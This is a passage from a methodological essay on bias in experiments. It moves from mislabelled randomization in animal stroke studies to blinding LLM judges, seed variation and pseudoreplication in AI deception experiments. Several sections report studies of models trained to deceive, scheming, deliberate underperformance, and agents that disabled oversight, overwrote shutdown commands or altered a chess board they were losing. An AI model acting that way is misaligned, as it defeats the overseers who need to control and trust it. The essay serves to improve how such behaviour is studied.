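The Swiss answers suggest that a could be much higher than 0.30. If 86% of experiments are randomized and 44% of papers report it, then 42 of every 56 papers that don't report randomization, or 75%, describe randomized experiments. The gap would then shrink from 20 points to 5, even if every claim of randomization were true. If a quarter of the claims were also false, 75% of the papers in each group would describe randomized experiments, and the gap would disappear. Reviewers would wrongly conclude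 that randomization made no difference, even though the drug's apparent benefit doubles without it.

The formula also gives an estimate of the true gap from the observed one. Crossley and colleagues found a randomization gap of 7.0 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 15.1. If a was 0.30 and b was 0.25, the true gap would be about 16 points, with an interval from about −3 to 34. The corrected result would still be uncertain, but the correction shows that the small randomization gap in stroke studies is weak evidence that randomization hardly matters.

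Mislabelling is a less convincing explanation for why drug effects differ little between studies that do and don't report blinded assessment of infarct volume. In the Swiss survey, 47% of respondents said they normally blind the assessor and 27% said they had reported it. At those rates, about 27% of the studies that don't report blinding would have used it. Correcting for this would raise Crossley and colleagues' gap of 2.1 points only to about 3, or to about 4 if a quarter of the reports of blinding were also false.

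Reviewers sometimes treat the average effect in papers that claim a safeguard as an unbiased estimate of the drug's effect. In the example, that average is 25%, which is 5 points too high. If some of the NXY-059 studies that reported randomization were not randomized, the 20.3% reduction in infarct volume would also be too high.

All of this assumes that the mislabeled papers are otherwise typical. Laboratories that randomize without mentioning it might be careless in other ways, or they might be unusually careful but write short methods sections. If the mislabeled papers are typical, wrong labels can shrink a gap but can't reverse it unless a and b add up to more than 1. In that case, randomization would have to be more common in papers that don't mention it than in papers that report it, which is hard to believe. So the hydrogen sulfide result, in which papers that reported randomization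 found larger benefits than the rest, probably has some other cause.

### Whether silence means the step was skipped

Many reviewers would say that laboratories rarely randomize without reporting it. Randomizing takes some effort and mentioning it takes one word, so authors who had done it would normally say so. Crossley and colleagues write that under-reporting seems to be rare, citing a 2006 CAMARADES monograph. Kousholt and colleagues also say there is evidence that researchers who do not report a safeguard against bias have not used it.

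In other work, CAMARADES researchers are less certain that unreported safeguards were not used. *Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia* mentions the survey in which some stroke authors said they had used safeguards without reporting them. In their 2009 guidance, Macleod and colleagues write that many groups already work to high standards and that they hope these groups will now report this in full, which implies that some had taken precautions they did not report.

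Whether an unreported safeguard was also not used probably depends on the safeguard. Blinding a surgeon takes a colleague's help throughout the experiment, and researchers who arranged this would probably mention it, so the 3% to 11% of stroke studies that report it may be close to the true share. Randomizing is easier to do and easier to forget to mention. A missing report is therefore the strongest evidence of a missing safeguard in the case of blinded surgery, which may be one reason why that comparison shows the clearest gap.

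Some papers that don't mention randomization describe experiments that could not have been randomized. In the Danish sample from 2018, 17 of the 250 papers compared genetic strains, or the same animals before and after a treatment. None explained that randomization did not apply. Reviewers who count these papers as non-randomized are correct, but they are grouping them with experiments that could have been randomized.

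Even if every paper that doesn't mention randomization did skip it, false claims of randomization would still distort the comparison. With a = 0 and b = 0.25, the 20-point gap in the example would fall to 15 points.

### Whether a claim means the step was taken

Most authors who claim randomization do not say how they randomized. *Reporting preclinical anesthesia study (REPEAT)* (Fergusson, Avey and colleagues, 2019) examined 604 papers from four anesthesiology journals. Two newer reviews cover treatments for spinal cord injury in rats, one using particles released by stem cells (*Repair of spinal cord injury by bone marrow mesenchymal stem cell-derived exosomes*) and the other a plant extract (*Intervention of Astragalus Membranaceus Extract in rats of spinal cord injury*).

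| Papers | Claimed randomization | Also gave the method |
|---|---|---|
| British and American papers, mostly 2003 to 2005 (Kilkenny and colleagues) | 32 | 3 (9%) |
| Danish papers, 2009 (Kousholt and colleagues) | 60 | 3 (5%) |
| Danish papers, 2018 (Kousholt and colleagues) | 102 | 15 (15%) |
| Anesthesiology papers, 2008 to 2016 (Fergusson and colleagues) | 319 | 63 (20%) |
| Spinal cord injury, stem cell particles | 30 | 1 (3%) |
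| Spinal cord injury, plant extract | 13 | 2 (15%) |

Stroke researchers do not seem to do much better. *Effect of Panax notoginseng Saponins on Focal Cerebral Ischemia-Reperfusion in Rat Models* reviewed 14 papers on another plant extract. Only four described their randomization method, and most of the others only mentioned randomization.

Animals may have been randomized even if the paper doesn't describe the method. Most laboratories that leave it out may have used a random number table and thought it too ordinary to mention. But readers can't tell them apart from laboratories that picked animals haphazardly from the cage, and the surveys suggest that some did. Nobody has measured how many, so the 10 in 40 in the example is a guess.

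A paper that reports blinding may have blinded the assessment of only some outcomes. Fergusson and colleagues found that 57 papers reported blinded assessment of every outcome, while 188 reported it for only some. In more than half of those 188, tissue measurements were among the blinded outcomes. A stroke laboratory might blind the person tracing the infarct but not the one scoring how the animal walks. Reviewers who credit its paper with blinded assessment and then compare behavior scores would count an unblinded result as blinded. This could be one reason Hirst and colleagues found only a small gap for behavior.

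In their guidance, Macleod and colleagues try to prevent unsupported claims of randomization and blinding by asking researchers to name their method of randomization and describe how they concealed group allocation and blinded the assessment. They do not accept a citation to an earlier paper in place of these details.

Pressure to report could also make the labels less accurate. An author who must fill in a checklist before publication has a reason to write "randomized" whatever happened in the laboratory. If fewer papers omit randomization and more claim it falsely, comparing papers that mention it with those that don't will reveal less about bias, even though papers seem to be improving. The Danish figures are mildly encouraging, because the share of claims that described a method rose from 5% to 15% between 2009 and 2018.

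Researchers can make their claims easier to check by publishing their plan before the experiment. The seven Italian laboratories in *Multicenter Translational Trial of Remote Ischemic Conditioning in Acute Ischemic Stroke* registered their protocol on a public website and published their detailed methods before they randomized any animals. They planned to randomize the animals twice, first to a blocked artery or a sham operation in a 5:1 ratio, and then to receive the conditioning or not.

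A protocol published in advance prevents researchers from adding a safeguard to the description after the experiment, but it can't show that the surgeon followed the randomization list. Checking that requires records kept by someone outside the operating room, such as the assignments that the coordinating center of the Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN) held for every tagged animal.

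## Scoring AI transcripts with and without knowledge of the condition

Some AI safety experiments resemble a drug test on rats. Researchers train a copy of a language model to behave badly, for example to mislead users about its work, and then give the altered model and the unaltered control the same tasks. Each run produces a transcript, a record of what the model wrote and did. Someone labels each transcript as deceptive or not, and the result of the experiment is the difference between the two groups' rates of deceptive transcripts. A transcript's condition is the group it comes from.

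An experiment may produce thousands of transcripts, so instead of having a person label them, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Either kind of judge has to decide whether a vague or incomplete statement was deceptive, which is at least as subjective as scoring how a rat walks. In animal experiments, raters who knew which group each animal was in tended to exaggerate effects on subjective outcomes.

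### What can reveal the condition

A human rater often knows the condition because they ran the experiment, but an LLM judge has only its training and the text that researchers send it, so they can blind it just by controlling that text. The text can still reveal the condition in several ways. A script may send each transcript under a file name such as "deceptive_model_run_12". The system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation, may contain the instruction that defines the treated group. The model may mention its own name. The researchers may also state their hypothesis in the judge's instructions, for instance by asking it to look for signs that training has made the model dishonest.

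*K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on scientific requests, describes one way to block some of these routes. The researchers replaced directory names with codes, deleted model and company names from the agents' own text, and withheld the cost of each run, since prices can identify the company. The judges could still open the files each agent produced. The researchers note that these steps do not remove writing style, so the transcript can still reveal its source.

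### How a biased judge creates a difference

Suppose the altered model and the control deceive equally often, in 10% of runs. The judge catches 90% of the deceptive transcripts from either model. It wrongly flags 5% of the honest transcripts from the control, but 12% of the honest ones from the altered model. With 1,000 transcripts from each model, the counts are:

| | Control | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
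| Deceptive transcripts | 100 | 100 |
| Deceptive transcripts flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Honest transcripts | 900 | 900 |
| Honest transcripts flagged | 45 | 108 |
| Measured rate of deception | 13.5% | 19.8% |

The researchers would report that the training raised the rate of deception from 13.5% to 19.8%, although it had no effect. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a thousand experiments, and scoring more transcripts would only make the false result look more certain.

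In general,

measured rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-flag rate

When the behavior is rare, nearly all transcripts are honest, so false flags distort the results more. If both models deceived in 1% of runs, the measured rates would be about 6% and 13%, and the altered model would seem twice as deceptive as the control. A judge that makes the same errors in both groups distorts the comparison less. With a false-flag rate of 5% in both, a true rise from 10% to 20% would be measured as a rise from 13.5% to 22%.

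Researchers can check an LLM judge against human labels, but correcting its scores with a single overall error rate does not remove the bias. In the example, pooling the two groups would give a false-flag rate of 8.5%. Correcting both measured rates with that figure gives about 6% for the control and 14% for the altered model, a larger false difference than before. Correcting each group with its own false-flag rate gives 10% for both. Researchers therefore need enough human labels from each condition, made by people who don't know which condition they are reading.

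Knowing the condition could raise even a careful judge's false-flag rate. Suppose an evasive phrase is twice as common in deceptive transcripts as in honest ones. A judge that starts from a 10% chance of deception should raise its estimate to 18% on seeing the phrase, and would probably not flag the transcript. A judge told that the model was trained to deceive might start at 60%, end at 75% and flag it. This reasoning is sensible for a single transcript and may make the verdict more accurate, but it makes a comparison between the groups circular, because the evidence that the training worked then depends on the judge's assumption that it did.

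### Changing the name on the text

Several experiments have measured how labels affect LLM judges by keeping a text the same and changing only the name attached to it. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked three leading models to score the writing in four of Popov's unpublished documents from 0 to 10. Each document appeared under six file names, of which one was neutral, two contained a person's name and three contained the name of an AI model. Each model scored every version 152 times, for 10,944 scores in all.

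On average, an AI's name changed the score by 0.1 to 0.2 points. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored documents lower when the file name credited an AI, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them higher. Effects on single documents were larger. Claude Sonnet 5.5's average score for one book excerpt varied by 0.85 points across the six names, close to half the gap between its best- and worst-scoring documents. Compared with the names of rival AIs, the name Claude raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score for a sample exam answer by 0.75 and lowered its score for the book excerpt by 0.56. A label can therefore distort results on particular tasks even if its average effect is near zero.

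The name's effect also depended on how the judge saw it. In the main experiment, the file name was part of the prompt, and the name Claude raised the exam answer's score from 3.56 to 4.25. In a small follow-up, the judge opened an uploaded file instead, and the same name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each pick 20 story ingredients, such as an event or a character, from the same list of 200. The same models then judged the selections on a 7-point scale. They scored a selection 0.29 to 0.57 points higher, depending on the criterion, when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to "another language model". The label had this effect whether or not it was true, and the effect was in the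 same direction for all ten judges. Without labels, the judges showed no preference for their own selections after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores.

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), an earlier study of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, found much larger shifts. Claude's texts received a preference score of 60% under their true label and 18.5% when labeled as Gemini's. The judges may have been responding to the reputations of these real products. A label such as "model trained to deceive" would also carry a reputation, which would bear directly on the question the judge has to answer.

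### Consequences, peers and expected answers

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, varied what the judge's prompt said about the consequences of the scores. They prepared 1,520 responses to test questions. Some were safe and correct, some subtly harmful, some refusals, and some openly harmful. Three judges labeled every response as safe or unsafe under four versions of the prompt, for 18,240 judgments in all. One version was neutral. The other three each added a short statement that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down, or that high-scoring models would reach millions of users.

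The judges became more lenient on average in all three cases, even when the statement warned of wide deployment, which Gupta and colleagues had expected to make them stricter. On the two safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), DeepSeek-R1 shifted the most. It flagged 33.1% of the 150 subtly harmful responses under the neutral prompt and 23.3% when told about deployment, a difference of about 15 responses. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, but a keyword search of that reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments, so a researcher who read only the judge's explanations would not have noticed the bias.

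Gupta and colleagues report an average shift of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points toward leniency. The figures in their detailed results are smaller, because the shift appeared mainly on one of the two safety benchmarks. The table shows the change in the share of responses flagged as unsafe, averaged over the three added statements and the four kinds of response.

| Judge | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
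| Qwen2.5-72B | −2.7 points | +0.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −2.9 points | −0.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.4 points | −1.6 points |

The experiment also had no control with an irrelevant statement of the same length, so part of the shift may come from the extra text and the heading that labeled it as important context. All three judges are open models from before 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

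Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested whether seeing other people's answers changes a judge's ratings. A model answered a question, read the answers of six simulated people, and answered again. Six judges rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the six people's answers and once with them in view. On questions about common misconceptions, the judge Mistral-7B gave lower ratings when it saw six wrong answers and higher ratings when it saw six correct ones, which multiplied its odds of giving a higher rating by about 1.9. Four other judges' ratings moved in the opposite direction and the sixth's hardly changed, so averaging the judges would have hidden most of these effects.

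The closest parallel to telling a judge the hypothesis comes from research on how models interpret social behavior. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, asked nine models to describe short animations of moving triangles. Three LLM judges then scored how much intention each description attributed to the triangles, from 0 to 5. The judges' prompt at first included the expected score for each clip, taken from studies of human adults. When the researchers noticed this, they had the judges rescore the same descriptions without it. The average for the clips that showed social interaction, which had expected scores of 4 to 5, fell slightly, from 2.46 to 2.31, and none of the study's main conclusions changed.

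These results suggest that the example's 7-point difference in false flags is plausible for ambiguous transcripts and high for plainly honest ones. The statements that Gupta and colleagues added moved the flag rate by at most about 4 points on correct and harmless responses, and by up to about 10 points on subtly harmful ones on the safety benchmarks. The comparison is rough, because revealing the condition gives the judge different information about each group, whereas a statement added to every prompt shifts both groups. Such a statement creates a false difference only if it affects one group's transcripts more.

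### The ape-language comparison

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with human ones, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. In the ape studies, researchers who knew what they hoped to find interpreted the signs themselves and noted the most impressive ones.

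The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn language, recorded the training sessions and counted the signs. The videos showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's breathing. They argue that research on scheming in AI models, like the ape studies, attributes human traits to its subjects too readily, relies on anecdotes, often lacks proper control conditions, and has no clear theory of what would count as evidence.

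Blinded scoring would help prevent biased selection of anecdotes. Researchers who read the altered model's transcripts looking for deception, and only skim the control's, will find more striking examples from the altered model even if the two behave alike. Blinding the scorer does not correct for leading prompts. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, the researchers told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then gave it a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. A blinded judge would correctly record that the model disabled it, just as a blinded rater accurately measures an infarct that a biased surgeon has enlarged.

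Defenders of scheming research can reply that the comparison is partly unfair. Most ape researchers left little for others to check, whereas an AI experiment produces a complete transcript that anyone with access can score again, and control runs are easy to add. Some of the studies that Summerfield and colleagues reviewed did include control instructions. A single transcript can also be enough to show that a model is able to deceive in some situation. Blinding becomes essential when the claim is about how often a model deceives, or how much more often it does so than in a control condition. Summerfield and colleagues say they call for better methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

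### Outcomes that a program can check

Some outcomes, such as whether an agent deleted a file, can be read from a log without interpretation, and knowing the condition cannot change what the log contains. Summerfield and colleagues mention experiments in which agents altered the board during a chess game they were losing, or overwrote a command that would have shut them down, and a program can detect both. Deciding whether a model meant to deceive anyone takes judgment. In another experiment they describe, models often switched to an answer that the researchers had hinted at, but mentioned the hint in only 20% to 30% of those cases. The researchers could count the switches reliably, but some people have gone further and interpreted the missing mentions as an attempt to deceive.

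*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times and combine the results. For 80.7% of the 60,112 evaluations, a program extracted a multiple-choice answer and compared it with the key, so blinding was unnecessary. The other 19.3%, about 11,600, tested whether a model refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, which required an LLM judge. Before the judge saw these outputs, Gringras gave each one a random identifier and removed the model's reasoning, traces of the scaffold and anything that identified the model.

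A scoring rule can be wrong even when it has no information about the groups. Gringras found that replacing the LLM judge with a simple classifier that looks for refusal keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. In a side test of commercial scaffolds, a mistake in the text pattern that extracted answers produced a false gap of 48 percentage points. Gringras found the mistake by reading the responses next to their scores. Asking the same questions in open-ended rather than multiple-choice form changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points, but the two forms used different scoring methods, so the models may have behaved the same in both.

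These errors are larger than most of the shifts that labels and added statements caused in the other experiments. For a researcher with limited time, reading a sample of transcripts next to their scores may be more useful than blinding the judge. But removing labels from transcripts takes little work, so there is little need to choose between the two.

### A blinding protocol with human raters

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, compared a model trained to interview psychiatric patients with the same model before that training. The design is that of an experiment on an altered model and its control, except that the researchers hoped the training would improve the model. They blinded nearly every step that involved a person.

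Thirty-two psychiatrists played patients in text conversations, following detailed scripts for 60 cases. In each case, the same psychiatrist talked to both models without knowing which was which. The researchers randomized the order, with each model going first equally often, and left 48 hours between the two conversations. They then reformatted the transcripts as standard clinical records and removed anything that identified the AI. Fifteen other psychiatrists scored the records. Each saw single transcripts, so they could not compare the two models' versions of a case side by side.

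Before unblinding, the researchers also fixed the main outcome, which was the number of cases in which the trained model had the higher total across 18 ratings of clinical skill and four of the diagnosis. It did in 46 of the 60 cases, or 76.7% (95% confidence interval 64.0% to 86.6%). Only one psychiatrist scored each transcript, so the researchers could not measure how well the raters agreed. If some raters were stricter than others, that would mostly add noise, as long as the assignment of transcripts did not favor either model.

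*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) used blinded scoring on a small scale in an alignment experiment, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The researchers gave models harmful material about finance or sports, either as demonstrations or as documents, and checked whether the models then gave misaligned answers to other questions. An LLM judge scored the answers, and two people rescored 320 of them, seeing only an anonymous number, the question and the answer. The two people disagreed about whether six of the answers were misaligned, and a third blinded rater settled those cases.

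The effect was so large that blinding could hardly have changed the conclusion. On a new set of questions, demonstrations led to misaligned answers 53% to 68% of the time, depending on the topic and format. Documents led to misaligned answers in only one format, 11% of the time. A judge that wrongly flags 7% more of the honest answers in one group could not produce a gap that large.

### When the text gives the group away

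Deleting names does not help if the treatment changes how the model writes. In the psychiatric study, the trained model's median interview had 60 turns, and the original's had 8. The original's longest interview had 17 turns, so more than half of the trained model's interviews were longer than any of the original's. A psychiatrist who had read a few of each could easily have sorted the rest by length. Schmidgall and colleagues found no significant correlation between the trained model's advantage and how much longer its interviews were (0.18, interval −0.09 to 0.43). This is mildly reassuring, but it does not show whether the raters recognized the groups. Asking them to guess each transcript's source, as a stroke laboratory can ask its raters, would have tested that directly.

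Researchers can run the same check on an LLM judge, or train a program to do the guessing. Chae and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their story ingredients. Without any writing to go on, it identified which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet the judges did not favor their own selections when the labels were missing. A recognizable source is therefore a sign that the scores may be biased, but does not prove it.

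The text can also mislead a judge that does not know which group it comes from. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on pairs of responses to safety-related prompts. In one test, the two responses were identical except that one began with an apology and a claim that the chatbot could not answer, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic version safer, with a net preference of 97 points out of 100, while another judge preferred the version without the apology by 49 points. When the researchers compared responses from two different models, adding the apology to one model's responses changed that model's win rate by up to 15 points. Swapping the order of the two responses changed it by up to 29 points.

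If training makes a model apologize more often but comply with harmful requests just as often, many of these judges would therefore rate it as safer. This would produce the example's unequal false-flag rates even under perfect blinding. The judges in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less easily misled. The risk is greater when an LLM judge supplied the reward during training, because the model can learn to write in ways that judge rates highly. Schmidgall and colleagues trained their model against a judge from Google's Gemini family. In simulated interviews, a Gemini judge found an improvement of 0.270 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a judge from OpenAI found 0.165.

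### When a judge needs context

Withholding too much information makes a judge less accurate. For example, a judge can hardly decide whether a model lied without knowing what was true. Guerra and colleagues asked judges to rate answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. Without the answer key, the judges rated the correct answers highly (4 or 5) only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% with the key. The key also widened the gap between the average ratings for correct and wrong answers from 1.59 to 3.30 points.

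*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares judges that can see the material they need with judges that can't, and shows how a careless check can hide the difference. On RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers with marked errors, a strict rule counted an error as found if the judge had quoted text that overlapped it. By this rule, judges without the material did slightly better (95% compared with 92%) because they quoted so much text. Under a second rule, a small language model decided whether the judge's complaint identified the error. The two rules agreed on 94% of the errors for judges with the material, but on only 70% for judges without it.

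It is sensible to give judges the information they need to score a transcript and withhold anything that only reveals its condition. Zhang and colleagues told their judges what each animation showed, so that they could tell whether a description was appropriate, but hid which model had written it. This works as long as the two kinds of information are separate, but in experiments on deception the system prompt often reveals the condition and is also needed for scoring. In a study of deliberate underperformance that Summerfield and colleagues describe, the treated model was instructed to answer dangerous questions wrongly. Showing the judge this instruction reveals the condition, but without it the judge may mistake a deliberate wrong answer for ignorance.

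One solution is to score the transcripts in two steps. A blinded judge, or a program with an answer key, first marks whether each answer is wrong. The researchers then check whether the same model gives the right answer under control instructions, which would show that it knew the answer. Neither step requires anyone to guess the model's intentions while knowing which condition it was in. Alternatively, Guerra and colleagues suggest having the judge rate the answer blind, then showing it the context and reporting whether the rating changes.

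### Blinded and unblinded scoring in alignment experiments

Nobody appears to have published an alignment experiment in which judges scored the same transcripts from an altered model and its control twice, once with the condition visible and once without. The experiments on labels, consequences and expected answers show that what a judge is told can change its verdicts, but they do not show how much knowing the condition inflates the measured difference between an altered model and its control. There is even less evidence about human raters of AI transcripts, and assuming that they are as biased as the people who scored animals or patients would be a guess.

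Researchers could easily run the comparison on existing transcripts. The judge would score each transcript three times, once without a label, once with its true condition, and once with the false one. If the false label raised the share of control transcripts that the judge flagged, the label would be responsible, since the text had not changed. Researchers would also have to include enough ambiguous transcripts, where labels probably matter most, and report each judge separately in case labels shift their scores in opposite directions. The cost would be low with LLM judges, since Popov's 10,944 scores cost about $36.

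## Randomization and concealment when the subjects are copies of one model

Blinded scoring guards against bias at the end of an experiment. Animal researchers also randomly assign animals to the treated and control groups at the start, so that unknown differences between the animals are spread evenly across both. Copies of an AI model seem to have no such differences to balance, because every copy has the same weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model responds.

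Crossley and colleagues made a weaker version of this argument about laboratory animals. In Hirst and colleagues' data, randomization made a difference but concealment and blinding made little, which they explained by the animals' similarity. Copies of one model are the extreme case of similarity, so by this reasoning an AI researcher could skip randomization altogether.

Copies of one model have the same weights, but what a copy does also depends on random draws, the hardware, the time of the run, the state of the test environment and the prompt. Some of these only add noise, which a researcher can reduce with more runs. Others can differ between the two conditions throughout the experiment, and more runs don't remove that bias.

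### Where differences come back

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each at random from a list of likely candidates. In a long task, one different token early on can lead to a different solution. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on the same 500 software tasks ten times per setup, for 60,000 attempts in all. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, depending on the setup. Scores on single tasks vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, the score on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs.

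Random draws affect both conditions alike, so they make a comparison less precise without favoring either side. Numerical differences between servers are harder to dismiss. At a temperature of 0, the model always chooses the most likely token, so its output should be the same every time, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still give varying answers. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can slightly change a sum. Servers process requests in batches, and according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), batch size can change that order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change is enough to switch which one the model chooses.

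Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured accuracy with 12 combinations of graphics chip, number of chips and batch size, all at temperature 0. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the combinations of 9.15 points on a small set of competition problems and 1.04 points on a set of 500 problems. With a 32-bit format, the standard deviations fell to 0 and 0.12 points. A researcher who runs the control on one machine and the altered model on another could mistake this variation for an effect, especially on a small test.

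The timing of queries may also matter. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The averaged scores showed no long-term drift, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of their variance and spanned 0.139 from peak to trough on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who ran every control query at the peak and every treated query at the trough would measure a sizable effect even if the treatment did nothing.

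Tschisgale and Wulff tested only one problem on one model, and their spectrum has no peak at exactly 24 hours, which they explain by the daily rhythm changing over the week. They suspect that providers use less computing when demand is high. Other evidence is mixed. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 answered faster at the weekend but performed about equally well over five days. *GardenBench* (2026) tested many models daily in the second half of August 2026 and found no trend, though the two DeepSeek V4 models fluctuated far more than Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.4 Mini. Some of that may be sampling noise. Providers can also update a model without changing its name, so an experiment that spans several weeks needs a dated version.

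Agents that edit files or send messages can leave them behind for the next run. If the researcher runs the control first, the altered model works in an environment that the control has already changed. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related assumption, "no interference", that treating one unit does not affect another's outcome. Published measurements of how much leftover files matter are hard to find. *SaaS-Bench* avoids the problem by restoring the same starting state before every run, so its wide range of scores has some other cause.

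The choice of prompts can matter more than any of this. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) revisits a 2025 study in which researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The model's answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered beforehand. The eight questions show that the behavior exists but exaggerate how common it is. They would also exaggerate the gap between the altered model and a control, because the researchers picked them for the altered model's answers.

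### When the intervention is a prompt

If the treatment is a change to the model's instructions, such as an added threat to shut it down, researchers can run the same tasks with and without it, so each task serves as its own control. A stroke experiment can't do this, because a mouse that has had a stroke with the drug can't have the same stroke again without it.

Suppose a researcher runs 200 tasks once under each prompt. The model deceives on 40 tasks under the control prompt and on 56 under the treatment prompt.

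| | Deceptive under control prompt | Honest under control prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive under treated prompt | 34 | 22 |
| Honest under treated prompt | 6 | 138 |

The model behaved the same way under both prompts on 172 of the 200 tasks, which carry no information about the difference. Of the 28 tasks on which its behavior changed, 22 changed toward deception. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 0.4% of the time. If the researcher ignores the pairing and compares 56 out of 200 with 40 out of 200, chance could plausibly explain the gap (P ≈ 0.06).

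Listing the differences task by task also shows whether a few tasks produce the whole effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which one setup beat another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, and a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300.

The unit in this design is the task. Ten answers to one prompt should be averaged and counted as one result, because they depend on the same wording. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups related data into clusters for this reason, and reports that treating each row as independent in one measurement would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. Results can also depend on how the treatment is worded, so a researcher who tests a single threat on 200 tasks needs to test several differently worded ones before claiming that threats in general make the model deceive.

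### When the intervention is training

Two copies of a model given the same training do not end up identical. A number called the random seed determines the order of the training examples and some of the starting values, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that both can change how the finished model behaves. If the claim is that a kind of training causes deception, each training run counts as one subject.

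Suppose researchers train one altered model and one control, collect 1,000 transcripts from each, and find deception in 16% of the altered model's transcripts and 10% of the control's. If the 2,000 transcripts were independent subjects, chance would almost never produce this gap (P < 0.001). But if the alteration has no effect on deception and the training seed alone moves a model's rate with a standard deviation of 4 points, two models would differ by 6 points or more about 30% of the time. The 1,000 transcripts from each model are like 1,000 photographs of one rat's brain, which would measure its infarct very precisely but wouldn't show whether the drug or the rat explains its size.

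The standard error of the gap, with *k* training runs per condition and *n* transcripts per run, is

√(2 × (s²/k + v/(k × n)))

where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *v* is the variance of a single transcript's score. With *s* = 4 points and a deception rate of about 13%:

| Training runs per condition | Transcripts per run | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.9 points |
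| 1 | 100,000 | 5.7 points |
| 5 | 200 | 2.9 points |

Collecting a hundred times as many transcripts from the same two models barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 1,000 over five runs halves it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term pseudoreplication for treating such transcripts as independent replicates, and describes the data as "one experimental unit, observed a million times". In a 2018 machine learning experiment cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Reimers and Gurevych compared single scores from two identical systems and found "significant" differences in up to 26% of comparisons, when a valid test would give about 5%.

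Transcripts are the right unit if the question is only about the model at hand, such as whether a company should release it. In that case, it does not matter whether an unlucky seed made the model deceptive.

### How much the seed changes

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks building new training data to fix small drops in accuracy. They then retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any difference they had been trying to explain. They calculate that they would have needed about 11 runs per condition to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the low score may come from an occasional failed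 run rather than from continuous variation between seeds.

Safety measurements also vary with the random seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small models on harmless instructions with five seeds each and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. The main finding held because every version fulfilled far more unsafe requests than the original model.

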